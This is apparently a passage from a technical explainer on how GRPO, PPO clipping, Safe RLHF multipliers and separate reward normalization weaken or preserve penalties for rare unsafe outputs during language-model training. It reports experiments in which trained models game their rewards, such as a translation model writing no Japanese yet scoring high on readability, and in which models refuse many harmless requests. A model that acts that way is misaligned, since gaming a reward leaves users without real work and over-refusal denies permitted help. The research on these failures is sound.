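| None | 19.6% |
| DPO | 17.9% |
| MDP-GRPO | 16.5% |
| GDPO | 16.1% |
| NGRPO | 16.1% |
| GRPO | 15.5% |
| Imitation combined with GRPO | 12.5% |
| ThinkSafe | 4.5% |
| Beacon | 1.9% |

MDP-GRPO, GDPO and NGRPO, variants of GRPO designed to restore lost training signals in other settings, did no better than plain GRPO here. ThinkSafe trains the model to imitate safe answers, and Beacon takes its reference answers from ThinkSafe's data. On this model, imitation alone produced most of the improvement. But on the two DeepSeek models, ThinkSafe did worse than plain GRPO, and Beacon did better than both.

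Beacon was also slightly more accurate than GRPO on reasoning benchmarks, at 80.6 per cent against 78.1 on Qwen3-8B. The ranking was the same when GPT-6 or human raters judged the answers. With one of the DeepSeek models, plain GRPO gave slightly fewer harmful answers on one benchmark, 18.8 per cent against 20.9, but it refused a quarter of the harmless requests, compared with 0.4 per cent for Beacon.

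The experiments leave some doubt about why Beacon works. Filtering can't create a comparison in an all-unsafe group, yet GRPO with only filtering added had a safety error of 5.2 per cent, a third of plain GRPO's. Adding the reference answers as well lowered the error to 2.4 per cent and raised the share of safe answers to harmful prompts during training from 24 to 50 per cent. (These error figures can't be quite the same average as before, because the version with both additions refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests, which alone would contribute 3.6 points to that average.) Removing only the reference answers from the full method raised the error from 1.9 to 4.7 per cent. The reference answers clearly help, but a larger part of the gain over GRPO must come from something else.

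The main experiments also used graded safety scores, so answers in an all-unsafe group seldom tie exactly, and GRPO rewards the least unsafe one. Chen and colleagues recognize this as a second way relative scores can mislead. Adding a fixed penalty to a helpfulness score causes the same problem. Subtracting the group's mean removes the −1000 that all eight answers share, so the most helpful violation gets a positive advantage.

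### A model that did not learn from 30 prompts

Groups in which every answer is safe give no training signal, and they may also have stalled a training run. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, safer. They worried that difficult prompts might produce only unsafe answers, with no safe ones to compare them to, so during training they added a system prompt that told the model to refuse harmful requests. They removed it for the final test.

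GRPO learned nothing from 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. Latif and colleagues suggest that the added instructions made groups too uniform. Eight refusals of a harmful request all earn the full reward, as do eight equally helpful answers to a harmless one. With eight prompts per step over 300 steps, each prompt was used about 80 times, so the few prompts that still produced differences in reward would have dominated training. Latif and colleagues present this as an explanation rather than a measured cause, and they did not report how many groups had identical rewards.

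Enlarging the set to 1,000 prompts didn't clearly solve the problem either. The model's reward on validation prompts rose while the safety instructions were present. Without them, 15.2 per cent of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 15.4 per cent before training, a difference well within the margin of error. In exploratory runs with 30 and 50 prompts, 21.3 and 23.7 per cent of answers were unsafe, but other settings may also have differed.

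A different method, *evolution strategies*, did learn from the same 30 prompts. It creates 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scores each on ten prompts, and moves the weights toward the copies that scored well. Because it compares models with each other, it can learn even if every answer to a given prompt gets the same score. With an added pull toward the original weights, it lowered the unsafe rate to 9.9 per cent. Without that pull, the rate was 13.8 per cent, and the improvement was uncertain.

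This doesn't show that groups with no training signal were GRPO's problem, because the two methods also differed in their training sets and in how many answers they sampled. Evolution strategies generated 90,000 answers and GRPO 19,200, although Latif and colleagues estimate that GRPO needed slightly more computation. Each method had only one training run, and the same AI judge scored the answers in both training and testing.

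### What can replace the missing comparison

Some remedies only change the advantages of the sampled answers, while others also add a safe answer. The table describes what each remedy does for a prompt on which nearly every answer is a violation.

| Remedy | Effect on an all-violating group of eight | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Larger groups | Makes such groups less common | More answers per prompt |
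| Dynamic sampling | Discards the group | Many discarded answers |
| Baseline from the whole batch | Pushes every violation down | Differences between prompts add noise |
| Virtual safe answer | Gives each violation −0.35 | No example of what to write instead |
| Safety instructions while sampling | Makes safe answers more likely to appear | Groups may become all safe |
| Safe reference answer | Raises the probability of a particular safe answer | Someone has to supply one for each prompt |

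Larger groups help most when either safe answers or violations are rare but not absent. At a violation rate of 99 per cent, 47 per cent of groups of 64 contain a safe answer, compared with 7.7 per cent of groups of eight. At a violation rate of 0.1 per cent, going from eight answers to 64 triples the expected push per prompt under GRPO but takes eight times the computation. Under Dr. GRPO the push hardly changes, so using the same computation for more prompts may work better.

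A batch-level baseline compares each answer with the average across all prompts in the batch. If 10 per cent of the batch's answers are violations, each violation gets −3 after normalization, even in an all-violating group. With centering alone, each gets −0.9 · P, which preserves the size of the penalty. The combination that worked best in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, the group's mean with the batch's standard deviation, doesn't penalize an all-violating group in this way, because subtracting the group's mean sets every advantage to zero when all the answers in a group have the same reward.

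If 99 per cent of a model's answers to a prompt are violations, giving the eight sampled ones a negative advantage mostly makes other violations more probable. With centering alone, subtracting the batch's mean instead of the group's raises the expected update by only about one seventh for groups of eight. The update is small because the policy produces so few safe answers, and no choice of baseline changes that. If the policy never produced a safe answer, the expected update would be zero under any baseline that doesn't depend on the answer.

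**Adding a virtual safe answer** has the same limit. NGRPO (Negative-enhanced GRPO) calculates the mean and standard deviation as if the group contained one more answer with the best possible reward. In a group of eight violations, this gives each violation an advantage of −√(1/8), or about −0.35. In the toy case with a violation rate of 99 per cent, adding such an answer to all-violating groups strengthens the expected push by only about 13 per cent. This may be one reason NGRPO did no better than GRPO in Chen and colleagues' comparison, though that was one test on one model.

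RL-ZVP, a method for "zero-variance prompts", directly assigns a positive advantage when every answer in a group succeeded and a negative one when every answer failed. It scales this advantage by the model's uncertainty at each token. Chen and colleagues did not test RL-ZVP. When every sample in a group is a violation, it also only lowers the probability of those samples, so the same limit should apply.

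**A safe reference answer** gives the policy a safe example to learn from when its own samples contain none. The gradient that raises an answer's probability is strongest when the answer is improbable. In the toy case, at a violation rate of 99 per cent, training on one safe example gives an update about 38 times as large as GRPO's expected update. The size of this update doesn't depend on the penalty, so the developer controls it through the weight of the extra term.

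The model may apply the form of the reference answers too broadly and refuse harmless requests. When Chen and colleagues added reference answers to filtering, refusals of these requests rose from 10.2 to 14.4 per cent. With the separate rewards and the KL penalty on harmless prompts, refusals fell to 1.2 per cent. A developer who uses reference answers to enforce a prohibition therefore also needs harmless prompts in the training set and a reward that discourages refusing them.

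## Giving safety its own weight among several rewards

A reward that counts only violations doesn't teach a model to be useful, so trainers usually combine it with rewards for other qualities, such as correctness or format, and give each reward a weight. They can give safety a large weight to express a prohibition, but if they add the rewards together before normalizing them, the resulting penalty will be much smaller than the weight implies.

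To see this in the running example, split the reward into two parts. The usefulness reward is 0.5 for a safe answer and 1 for a risky one, whether or not it does damage. The *cost* is 1 for a violation and 0 for any other answer. With a safety weight λ, the total is

usefulness − λ · cost

A weight of 1001 reproduces the reward of −1000. Without normalization, the two kinds of answer break even at a weight of 50.

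### What normalization does to a weight

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loss of information with two answers to one prompt and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. Suppose one reward is for safety and the other for usefulness. The table shows the answers' advantages for different pairs of total rewards.

| Totals | What they may stand for | Sum, then normalize | Normalize each, then sum |
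|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Two violations, one of them useful | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | A useless violation and a useful safe answer | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | Two safe answers, one of them useful | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 1 and 1 | A useful violation and a useless safe answer | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

With summed rewards, training favors a useful violation over a useless one as strongly as it favors a useful safe answer over a useless violation.

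A derivation in Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, shows what happens to the weight in general. Let R be the usefulness reward and C the cost, and let σ_R, σ_C and σ_total be the standard deviations of R, C and the total within a group. Subtracting the group's mean from the total leaves

(R_i − mean of R) − λ · (C_i − mean of C)

Each distance from a mean equals a standard deviation times a standardized score Z. Dividing by σ_total therefore gives

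A_i = (σ_R / σ_total) · Z_R,i − (λ · σ_C / σ_total) · Z_C,i

The *effective weight* of safety is λ · σ_C / σ_total rather than λ. Because σ_total also grows with λ, increasing λ raises the effective weight only slightly. The next table shows this for a group of four safe and four risky answers, one of which is a violation.

| Safety weight λ | Effective weight of safety | Effective weight of usefulness |
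|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.008 |
| 1000 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |

Raising λ from 1 to 1,000 leaves the effective weight of safety at about 1 and divides the effective weight of usefulness by about 1,000. A third reward would lose influence too. Girgis and colleagues prove that changing one weight changes the influence of all the other rewards, because they share a divisor.

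In a group without a violation, σ_C is zero, so safety has an effective weight of 0 and usefulness has a weight of 1, whatever λ the developer chose. With a large λ, safety almost entirely determines the training update in 4 per cent of groups, and usefulness alone determines it in the other 96 per cent. This is why no penalty was large enough to deter risky answers when the trainer normalized within groups of eight.

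### Normalizing each reward before weighting it

The usual remedy is to normalize the rewards separately and add them afterward. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, propose the simplest version:

A_i = Z_1,i + Z_2,i + … + Z_K,i

They prove that with summed rewards, an uncorrelated reward's correlation with the advantage is its own standard deviation divided by that of the total. Training therefore mostly follows the reward that varies most. With separate normalization, each of K uncorrelated rewards has a correlation of 1/√K. (Both results assume very large groups.)

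Their translation experiment shows that summed rewards can fail badly. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. In one example, the model trained with GRPO wrote no Japanese but scored 0.99 for readability. Across the test set, an AI judge preferred its translations to those of the untrained model in 35.6 per cent of comparisons. When the rewards were normalized separately, the figure was 68.8 per cent.

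GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, adds weights and a further normalization:

1. Normalize each reward within the group.
2. Multiply each normalized reward by its weight and add the results.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch and divide by their standard deviation.

The last step keeps the updates from growing as the trainer adds rewards. Without it, training sometimes failed to converge.

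In the running example, the first two steps make the safety weight effective again. With four safe and four risky answers per group, normalized usefulness gives each risky answer +1. The normalized cost contributes −0.015 times the safety weight on average, so the average advantage of a risky answer is

1 − 0.015 · (safety weight)

With equal weights, training still favors risky answers, but a safety weight above about 67 reverses this. When only one answer in eight is risky, the break-even weight is 100. A weight somewhat above 100 therefore continues to deter risky answers as they become rarer, which no weight does when the trainer normalizes the sum. The third step can partly restore the problem in small batches, because a batch without a violation has a much smaller divisor than a batch with one.

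When two rewards are each 0 or 1 and have equal weights, normalizing them separately can't recover a signal from three answers that all have a total of 1. Each answer gets 1 on one reward and 0 on the other, so its normalized scores are exact opposites and cancel. A useful unsafe answer stays tied with a useless safe one until the developer makes the weights unequal. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that separate normalization can also recover a signal when three answers all have a total of 1.

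Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, also preserves the weights. But Liu and colleagues found a serious drawback when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correct tool calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for following the required format.

| Training | Answers in the correct format | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 17.9% |
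| GRPO | 76.3% | 30.2% |
| GRPO without the division | 0% | 29.3% |
| GDPO | 80.7% | 32.8% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the 0 per cent to unstable training, but the scales of the rewards may also have contributed. The correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, and without the division, the format reward could not regain its influence in groups where correctness was tied. If a developer uses centering alone to preserve a penalty of 1000, the model may not learn from the smaller rewards.

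### What separate normalization still discards

Normalizing each reward separately removes its original scale. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying any reward by a positive constant doesn't change how MO-GRPO ranks two answers. They present this as an advantage, because nobody has to match the scales of different reward models. It also means that a penalty of 1000 per violation has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so the developer has to set the importance of safety through the weight applied after normalization.

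A single weight still applies equally to a rude reply and a lethal instruction. To preserve the difference in severity, a developer can give each kind of violation its own cost and weight.

The inflation of small penalties also gets worse, because it can now affect every reward in every group and because a large safety weight multiplies the inflated differences. This can happen when the safety score is graded, but not when every harmless answer has a cost of exactly 0.

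Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, decided against normalizing each reward separately because that would eliminate the rewards' relative scale. They center the advantages for each reward, then divide them all by the standard deviation of their sum over the batch. This preserves a ratio of 1000 to 1 between two rewards. The combined advantage is the same as if the trainer had added the rewards first and then normalized over the batch, so its size has the same limit. But keeping the parts separate allows the trainer to give some rewards priority.

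To do this, the trainer computes a separate update for each reward. If the update for a lower-priority reward, g_low, points partly against that for a higher-priority one, g_high, the trainer replaces g_low with

g_low − (g_low · g_high / |g_high|²) · g_high

This removes the part of the lower-priority update that would undo the higher-priority one. In Munn and colleagues' experiments, completing the task had priority over side terms such as penalties on motor effort. Their method improved on PPO by an average of 4.6 per cent across 13 simulated robot tasks. A developer could give safety priority instead, but they did not test this. The priority would also have no effect in a batch without violations, because such a batch produces no safety update.

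### Letting a limit set the weight

A developer can set a limit on violations and let an algorithm adjust the weight, rather than choosing the weight directly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) brought this approach to RLHF, using a separate cost model for harm.

Their annotators compared answers by harmfulness and also labeled each answer safe or unsafe. For a pair in which answer w is more harmful than answer l, the cost model minimizes

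−log σ(C_w − C_l) − log σ(s_w · C_w) − log σ(s_l · C_l)

where C is the predicted cost and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, as if annotators had compared every answer with an imaginary one exactly on the border.

The labels supply the zero point that comparisons lack. A model trained only on the first round of comparisons correctly classified 55.4 per cent of test answers as safe or unsafe, little better than guessing. The cost model trained with labels reached 95.6 per cent. Even with labels, the size of a cost doesn't measure severity, as in other Bradley–Terry models. Some preference losses use safety labels directly.

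Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in two later rounds. But very safe answers can then offset violations. Suppose the cost model gives harmless answers −5 and violations +10. In the running example, a policy that always took the risk would average −4.85, well below the −3 limit.

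The weight on the cost is a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ. After each step, the trainer changes it by

new log λ = log λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

where α is a learning rate. The weight rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls when it is below. The policy trains on

(reward advantage − λ · cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

At λ = 1, helpfulness and safety each have a weight of one half. At λ = 1000, their weights are about 0.001 and 0.999. As λ grows, the total approaches the negative of the cost advantage instead of growing without limit. The divisor is the same for every answer in a training step, so it can't reverse a preference the way a group's standard deviation can.

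It does limit how strongly the multiplier can enforce a prohibition. Dai and colleagues include the KL penalty in both the reward and the cost in such a way that, after the division, it keeps its full strength β at every λ. Suppose that a violation costs 1 and anything else 0, and that β is 0.1, as in their training. Even with an unlimited λ, the best policy in the running example multiplies the odds of a risky answer by only

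exp(−0.01 / 0.1) ≈ 0.90

The trainer would need larger costs or a smaller β to do better.

Dai and colleagues published their experiments in 2024 but used Alpaca-7B, which is now a very old model. Three rounds of training lowered the share of answers that people labelled harmful from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. The later rounds included new prompts from deliberate attacks on the model, so the weighting method wasn't responsible for the whole improvement. To compare weighting methods directly, they tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

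Girgis and colleagues combine adjustable weights with GRPO. Each cost is either 0 or 1, so the average cost is the rate of violations, and safe answers can't offset violations. The weights of the main reward and all the costs add up to 1. A limit of zero would be a poor choice with this method, because a single violation would raise the safety weight and nothing would lower it again.

The first test of the method used an agent crossing a 10-by-10 grid with lava on a fifth of its tiles and a battery that ran down. The limits for stepping on lava and for a low battery were both 1 per cent. When the trainer summed the rewards before normalizing, both rates fell almost to zero early in training, even though the learned weights were small. With fixed weights, even a lava weight of 0.01 kept the agent almost entirely off the lava.

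Violation rates were probably near zero because normalization inflates small penalties in groups where all attempts reach the goal, or all fail. This might suit a developer who wants a strict prohibition, but these agents also reached the goal less often, and their results varied more between runs. With separate normalization, violation rates rose toward the permitted 1 per cent and the agents performed better.

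On the driving benchmark NAVSIM-v2, by contrast, summed rewards enforced the constraints too weakly. Girgis and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to plan a car's path and sampled 16 paths per scene. The benchmark's score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or runs a red light. Otherwise it is an average of terms such as progress and comfort. The table gives results for real scenes.

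| Training | Score | Paths within the drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 78.9% |
| Benchmark score as the reward | 0.612 | 80.0% |
| Equal weights, summed first | 0.445 | 62.5% |
| Equal weights, normalized separately | 0.490 | 66.1% |
| Hand-tuned weights, summed first | 0.463 | 64.3% |
| Hand-tuned weights, normalized separately | 0.623 | 76.5% |
| Adjustable weights, summed first | 0.743 | 88.7% |
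| Adjustable weights, normalized separately | 0.774 | 92.8% |
| PPO with adjustable weights | 0.737 | 89.1% |

The hand-tuned weights were 0.8 for staying within the drivable area and 0.05 for progress and comfort. Yet when the trainer summed the rewards, the model left the drivable area more often than before training, while its progress score rose from 0.836 to 0.967. In scenes where all 16 paths met the safety requirements, or all broke the same ones, normalization would have restored progress and comfort to full size, however small their weight. The adjustable weights had the same problem. The weight on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but with summed rewards the model still missed the 99 per cent target.

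Separate normalization gave better scores in all three comparisons, but it also missed the target. On synthetic scenes that required the car to correct a bad starting position, PPO with adjustable weights scored slightly higher (0.536 versus 0.516).

Girgis and colleagues also warn that a constraint the model can't meet may stop progress on the others, because its weight keeps rising and leaves less for them. They therefore set lower accuracy targets for smaller models when training language models on arithmetic.

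### Paying for usefulness only when the answer is safe

Adding log-sigmoid scores makes it harder for usefulness to compensate for a violation. A *conditional reward* makes it impossible, because an answer earns the usefulness reward only if its safety score reaches a threshold:

usefulness paid = usefulness if safety ≥ threshold, otherwise 0

Llama 2's rule of ignoring helpfulness when the safety score is very low is similar.

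Liu and colleagues tested conditional rewards on mathematics, where an easy reward for answers of at most 4,000 tokens competed with a harder one for correctness. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both GRPO and GDPO maximized the length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they then tried to prioritize correctness by lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, hardly changed at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. A safety reward may be similarly easy, since a model can earn it by refusing everything.

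They next paid the length reward only for correct answers:

| Method | Length reward | AIME accuracy | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | for any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | for any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Making the length reward conditional improved accuracy under both methods but produced more overlong answers. It also made the effect of the weights more predictable, since each reduction in the length weight led to more overlong answers.

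A conditional reward still deters violations only weakly when they are rare. In the running example, withholding the usefulness reward from violations gives the risky kind an average of 0.99, compared with 0.5 for the safe kind. Withholding the reward is equivalent to a penalty of 1, far below the 50 needed. Adding a point for every safe outcome doesn't change the preference either, because the averages become 1.98 and 1.5.

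The second row of the driving table shows a strict version of this approach, in which any serious violation reduced the whole reward to zero. The model scored 0.612, below its starting score of 0.651. Girgis and colleagues attribute the drop to lost information, since all violating paths receive zero however good they are otherwise. But the model also took more risks. Its progress score rose from 0.836 to 0.944, while the share of paths without an at-fault collision fell from 95.3 to 89.7 per cent. This would be expected if a reward of zero was too mild a penalty for an occasional collision.

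### Overriding the advantage of a violation

The trainer can also leave safety out of the normalization entirely. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, do this in a method called T²-GRPO, which they used to train a model to talk with simulated dementia patients. The trainer calculates the advantage of each conversation in three steps:

1. It ranks the group's conversations on each performance reward and spreads the ranks evenly from −1 to 1, with tied conversations sharing the middle rank.
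2. It adds the scores for three rewards on the whole conversation and two on each turn, which measure changes in the patient's distress and resistance.
3. If a safety judge finds a violation, it discards this sum and gives every turn in the conversation an advantage of −λ.

The constant is added after normalization, so its size doesn't depend on what else is in the group. Even if every conversation in a group is a violation, each gets −λ, whereas GRPO would give each zero if safety were the only reward. Like other methods that only make violations less likely, this helps little when the model almost never produces a safe alternative.

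Song and colleagues state that a violating conversation always gets a lower advantage than any clean one in its group. Their formulas guarantee this only if λ is greater than 5, because a clean conversation that ranks last on all five rewards gets an advantage of −5. Deterring a gamble can require a much larger λ. In the running example, with one usefulness reward and groups of eight, the ranks of risky and safe answers differ by about 1.14. If one in a hundred risky answers contains a violation, λ has to exceed about 114. A false alarm by the safety judge would then penalize a harmless answer just as heavily.

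They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,000 scenarios and tested it on 200 others, with a different AI judge.

| Training | Conversations with a violation | Quality of care |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0.47 |
| GRPO, rewards summed first | 11.5% | 0.67 |
| GDPO | 7.6% | 0.74 |
| GDPO with the override | 2.8% | 0.72 |
| T²-GRPO without the override | 6.8% | 0.82 |
| T²-GRPO | 2.1% | 0.82 |

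Separate normalization alone reduced violations here, although it had not improved on plain GRPO when Chen and colleagues trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. The override reduced violations more. It lowered quality slightly when added to GDPO, but not when used with the ranked scores and turn-by-turn rewards. Song and colleagues' judge looked for violations visible in the conversation, such as giving unsafe permission or coercing a distressed patient. The experiment therefore supports the override for behavior that a model can learn to recognize, but it didn't test gambles like the one in the running example, where the model can't predict which answers will do harm.

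## How far one clipped PPO update can suppress an output

Even if a violation reaches the policy update with a very large negative advantage, PPO limits how far it can lower the violation's probability. Generating answers is slow, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch, and all the steps on one batch together make up an *update*. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO measures the difference for each token by the ratio

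ρ = current probability / probability when sampled

In Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the objective to maximize for a token with advantage A is

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The permitted range runs from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and ε is often 0.2. While the ratio is inside the range, the push on the token is ρ · A · ∇ log π. Outside it, the result depends on the sign of the advantage:

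| Advantage | Ratio | Push on the token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | below 1 − ε | Upward, ρ · A |
| Positive | above 1 + ε | None |
| Negative | below 1 − ε | None |
| Negative | above 1 + ε | Downward, ρ · A, with no limit |

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines these cases into one condition. A token affects training only if A · (ρ − 1) ≤ 0 or |ρ − 1| ≤ ε. PPO therefore ignores a token only after its probability ratio ρ has moved more than ε from 1 in the direction the advantage A favors.

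Once a violation's probability falls below 80 per cent of its value at sampling, its gradient is zero, so a penalty of 1000 has no more effect than a penalty of 1. PPO will not lower the probability further until the trainer samples the violation again.

This limit improved results when Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Without clipping or a penalty on policy change, the average score was −0.39. With clipping, it was 0.76 at ε = 0.1, 0.82 at ε = 0.2 and 0.70 at ε = 0.3.

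### When the violation has become more probable

A sampled violation can also become more probable before PPO finishes with the batch, for example if other answers share its wording and have positive advantages, or if an older copy of the policy generated it. The downward push then grows with the probability ratio. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) notes that PPO's objective is unbounded when the advantage is negative and the ratio is above 1, but bounded in the other three combinations of advantage sign and ratio.

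Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a cap for this case. They trained agents for the video game *Honor of Kings* on data from many older policies, so very large ratios could occur. For negative advantages, their *dual-clip* objective is

max(min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), c · A)

with c = 3. They tested several other parts of their system separately, but not the dual clip. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) uses the same cap to train agents that browse the web, because a single token that was improbable at sampling could otherwise dominate the loss.

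The cap makes the objective flat when the ratio exceeds c, so it removes the push instead of holding it at three times the advantage. Suppose an old copy of the policy sampled a violation with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the current policy gives it 5 in 10,000. The ratio is 5, so plain PPO would push the violation down with five times its advantage, while dual-clip PPO would not push it down at all. A developer who trains on old samples should therefore count the violations whose ratios exceed the cap, because training has made these more probable.

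### Forty-two updates and a long wait

Fixed ratio limits make the permitted change in a token's probability proportional to its old probability, as *BandPO* (2026) points out. If a violation consists of a single token, ε = 0.2 lets its probability fall from 0.5 to 0.4 in one update, or from 0.01 to 0.008. After n updates at the limit, it is

starting probability · 0.8^n

To fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, it has to shrink by a factor of 10,000. This takes

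log 10,000 / −log 0.8 ≈ 41.3

or 42 updates in which the policy sampled the violation. The size of the penalty doesn't appear in this calculation.

The violation also becomes harder to sample as it becomes rarer. At a probability of 1 in a million, 1,024 samples for the same prompt contain it about once in 980 batches. If every batch has 1,024 such samples, the expected numbers are:

| Fall in probability | Updates that include the violation | Batches needed |
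|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | 21 | about 55 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | 21 | about 4,560 |

Nearly all of these batches contain no violation, so they do nothing to suppress it. Waiting for samples therefore soon takes far more batches than the clipped updates. The clip makes this worse by increasing the number of waits. If each sampled violation divided the probability by ten, four updates would be enough and would take only about 110 batches.

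Assuming a batch of 1,024 answers to one prompt is also generous. With groups of eight answers, the prompt would have to come up about 125,000 times on average to produce one violation at this rate. Training on related prompts can help, since it updates the same weights, but only if the model generalizes from one violation to another.

Meanwhile, the rest of training may make the violation more probable. Suppose that ordinary updates raise its probability by 0.1 per cent per batch. The occasional 20 per cent cuts balance this increase when

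1,024 · p · 0.223 = 0.001

where 0.223 is −log 0.8. The violation then settles near a probability of 4 in a million, and a larger penalty doesn't lower this figure if every cut already reaches the limit.

The clip also slows increases, which matters when safe answers to a prompt are rare. With an upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a one-token safe answer needs 51 updates to rise from a probability of 1 in a million to 1 in 100, and it has to be sampled for each update.

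### How the clip can favor the risky answer

In the running example, a violation has to outweigh many risky answers that turn out to be harmless. The clip can prevent this even when the trainer centers the rewards without dividing by their standard deviation.

Suppose that a single token determines whether an answer is safe or risky, that both kinds are equally likely, and that the trainer takes enough small steps for every update to reach the clip. With 64 answers per batch, about 28 per cent of batches contain a violation. An update raises the probability of a risky answer from 50 to 60 per cent if the batch has no violation, and lowers it to 40 per cent if it has one. Below 40 per cent, clipping removes the violation's gradient, while the harmless risky answers in the same batch still have positive advantages and push the probability back up.

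On average, the next probability is

0.28 · 40 + 0.72 · 60 ≈ 54 per cent

so training makes the risky kind more probable despite the correct advantages. The penalty determines the direction of an update but no longer its size. Larger batches help, as they do with normalization over a batch. Taking fewer or smaller steps also helps, because the updates then stay inside the clip range, where the size of the advantage still counts.

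### What the clip does not limit

The figure of 42 updates assumes a violation of one token. PPO clips each token separately, so if all the tokens of a 20-token output fall to 80 per cent of their probability, the whole output falls to

0.8^20 ≈ 0.012

or about 1 per cent of its old probability. Two such updates would take it from 1 in 100 to about 1.3 in a million.

This speed applies only to that exact wording. A destructive command may share most of its tokens with harmless commands and differ only in the path. The shared tokens shouldn't become less probable, but GRPO usually gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it makes them all less probable. PPO with a good critic can put most of the negative advantage on the path, but then the one-token limit applies again.

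The clip also doesn't act on the first step of a batch, because the ratio is still 1. Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives are then equal to first order. According to Lambert, trainers commonly take one to four steps per batch. If they take only one, the clip normally never acts.

Suppose that an advantage of −1 lowers a rare token's logit by 0.01 in one step. A lone violation in a group of eight gets a normalized advantage of −2.65, so four steps lower the token's probability by about 10 per cent, which is too little to reach the clip. With an unnormalized advantage of −1000, the first step lowers the logit by 10 and divides the probability by about 22,000, and PPO's clip can't stop this. In practice, gradient clipping and the Adam optimizer usually shrink such a step.

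The ratio doesn't always start at 1, because the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this in a 30-billion-parameter model and found the ratio highly volatile for improbable tokens. The ratio for a rare violation might therefore start below 0.8, and clipping would then remove its gradient even on the first step.

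Later steps can also carry a ratio past the limit. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) measured ratios in simulated robot tasks with ε = 0.2, which sets an upper limit of 1.2. More than 30 per cent of the ratios ended outside the permitted range on three of the tasks, and the largest ratios exceeded 4 on every task. By comparison, *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) treats ratios between 0.5 and 2 as close enough to the old policy to be effectively controlled.

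A clipped ratio can keep moving outward because PPO removes only the clipped sample's own gradient. Other samples change the same weights, and if their gradients point in a similar direction, they push the ratio further out. Optimizer momentum can have the same effect. Wang, He and their coauthors checked over a million samples and found that in 25 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the task, the overall gradient met their condition for pushing a clipped ratio further out. Clipping still mattered, since the agents failed without it or with ε raised to 0.6.

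The proposed remedy, *rollback*, reverses the slope of the objective outside the clipping range. It kept probability ratios closer to the limits and improved results on four of the six robot tasks. But once a violation's ratio has fallen below 0.8, the reversed gradient raises its probability again, in proportion to the size of its advantage, so a larger penalty would produce a stronger push upward. Rollback is useful for controlling the size of each update but is a poor choice for enforcing a prohibition.

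### What newer variants do to a violation

Many recent variants try to let the probabilities of rare tokens change faster. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that hard clipping mostly affects tokens with low probability. Researchers have focused mostly on rare tokens that training should make more probable, such as an unusual but useful step in a solution. How each variant affects violations depends on how it treats negative advantages.

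DAPO raises the upper clipping limit and leaves the lower one unchanged. With Qi and colleagues' limits of 1.28 and 0.8, a rare safe answer would need 38 updates instead of 51 to rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. A one-token violation would still need 42 updates to fall by the same factor of 10,000.

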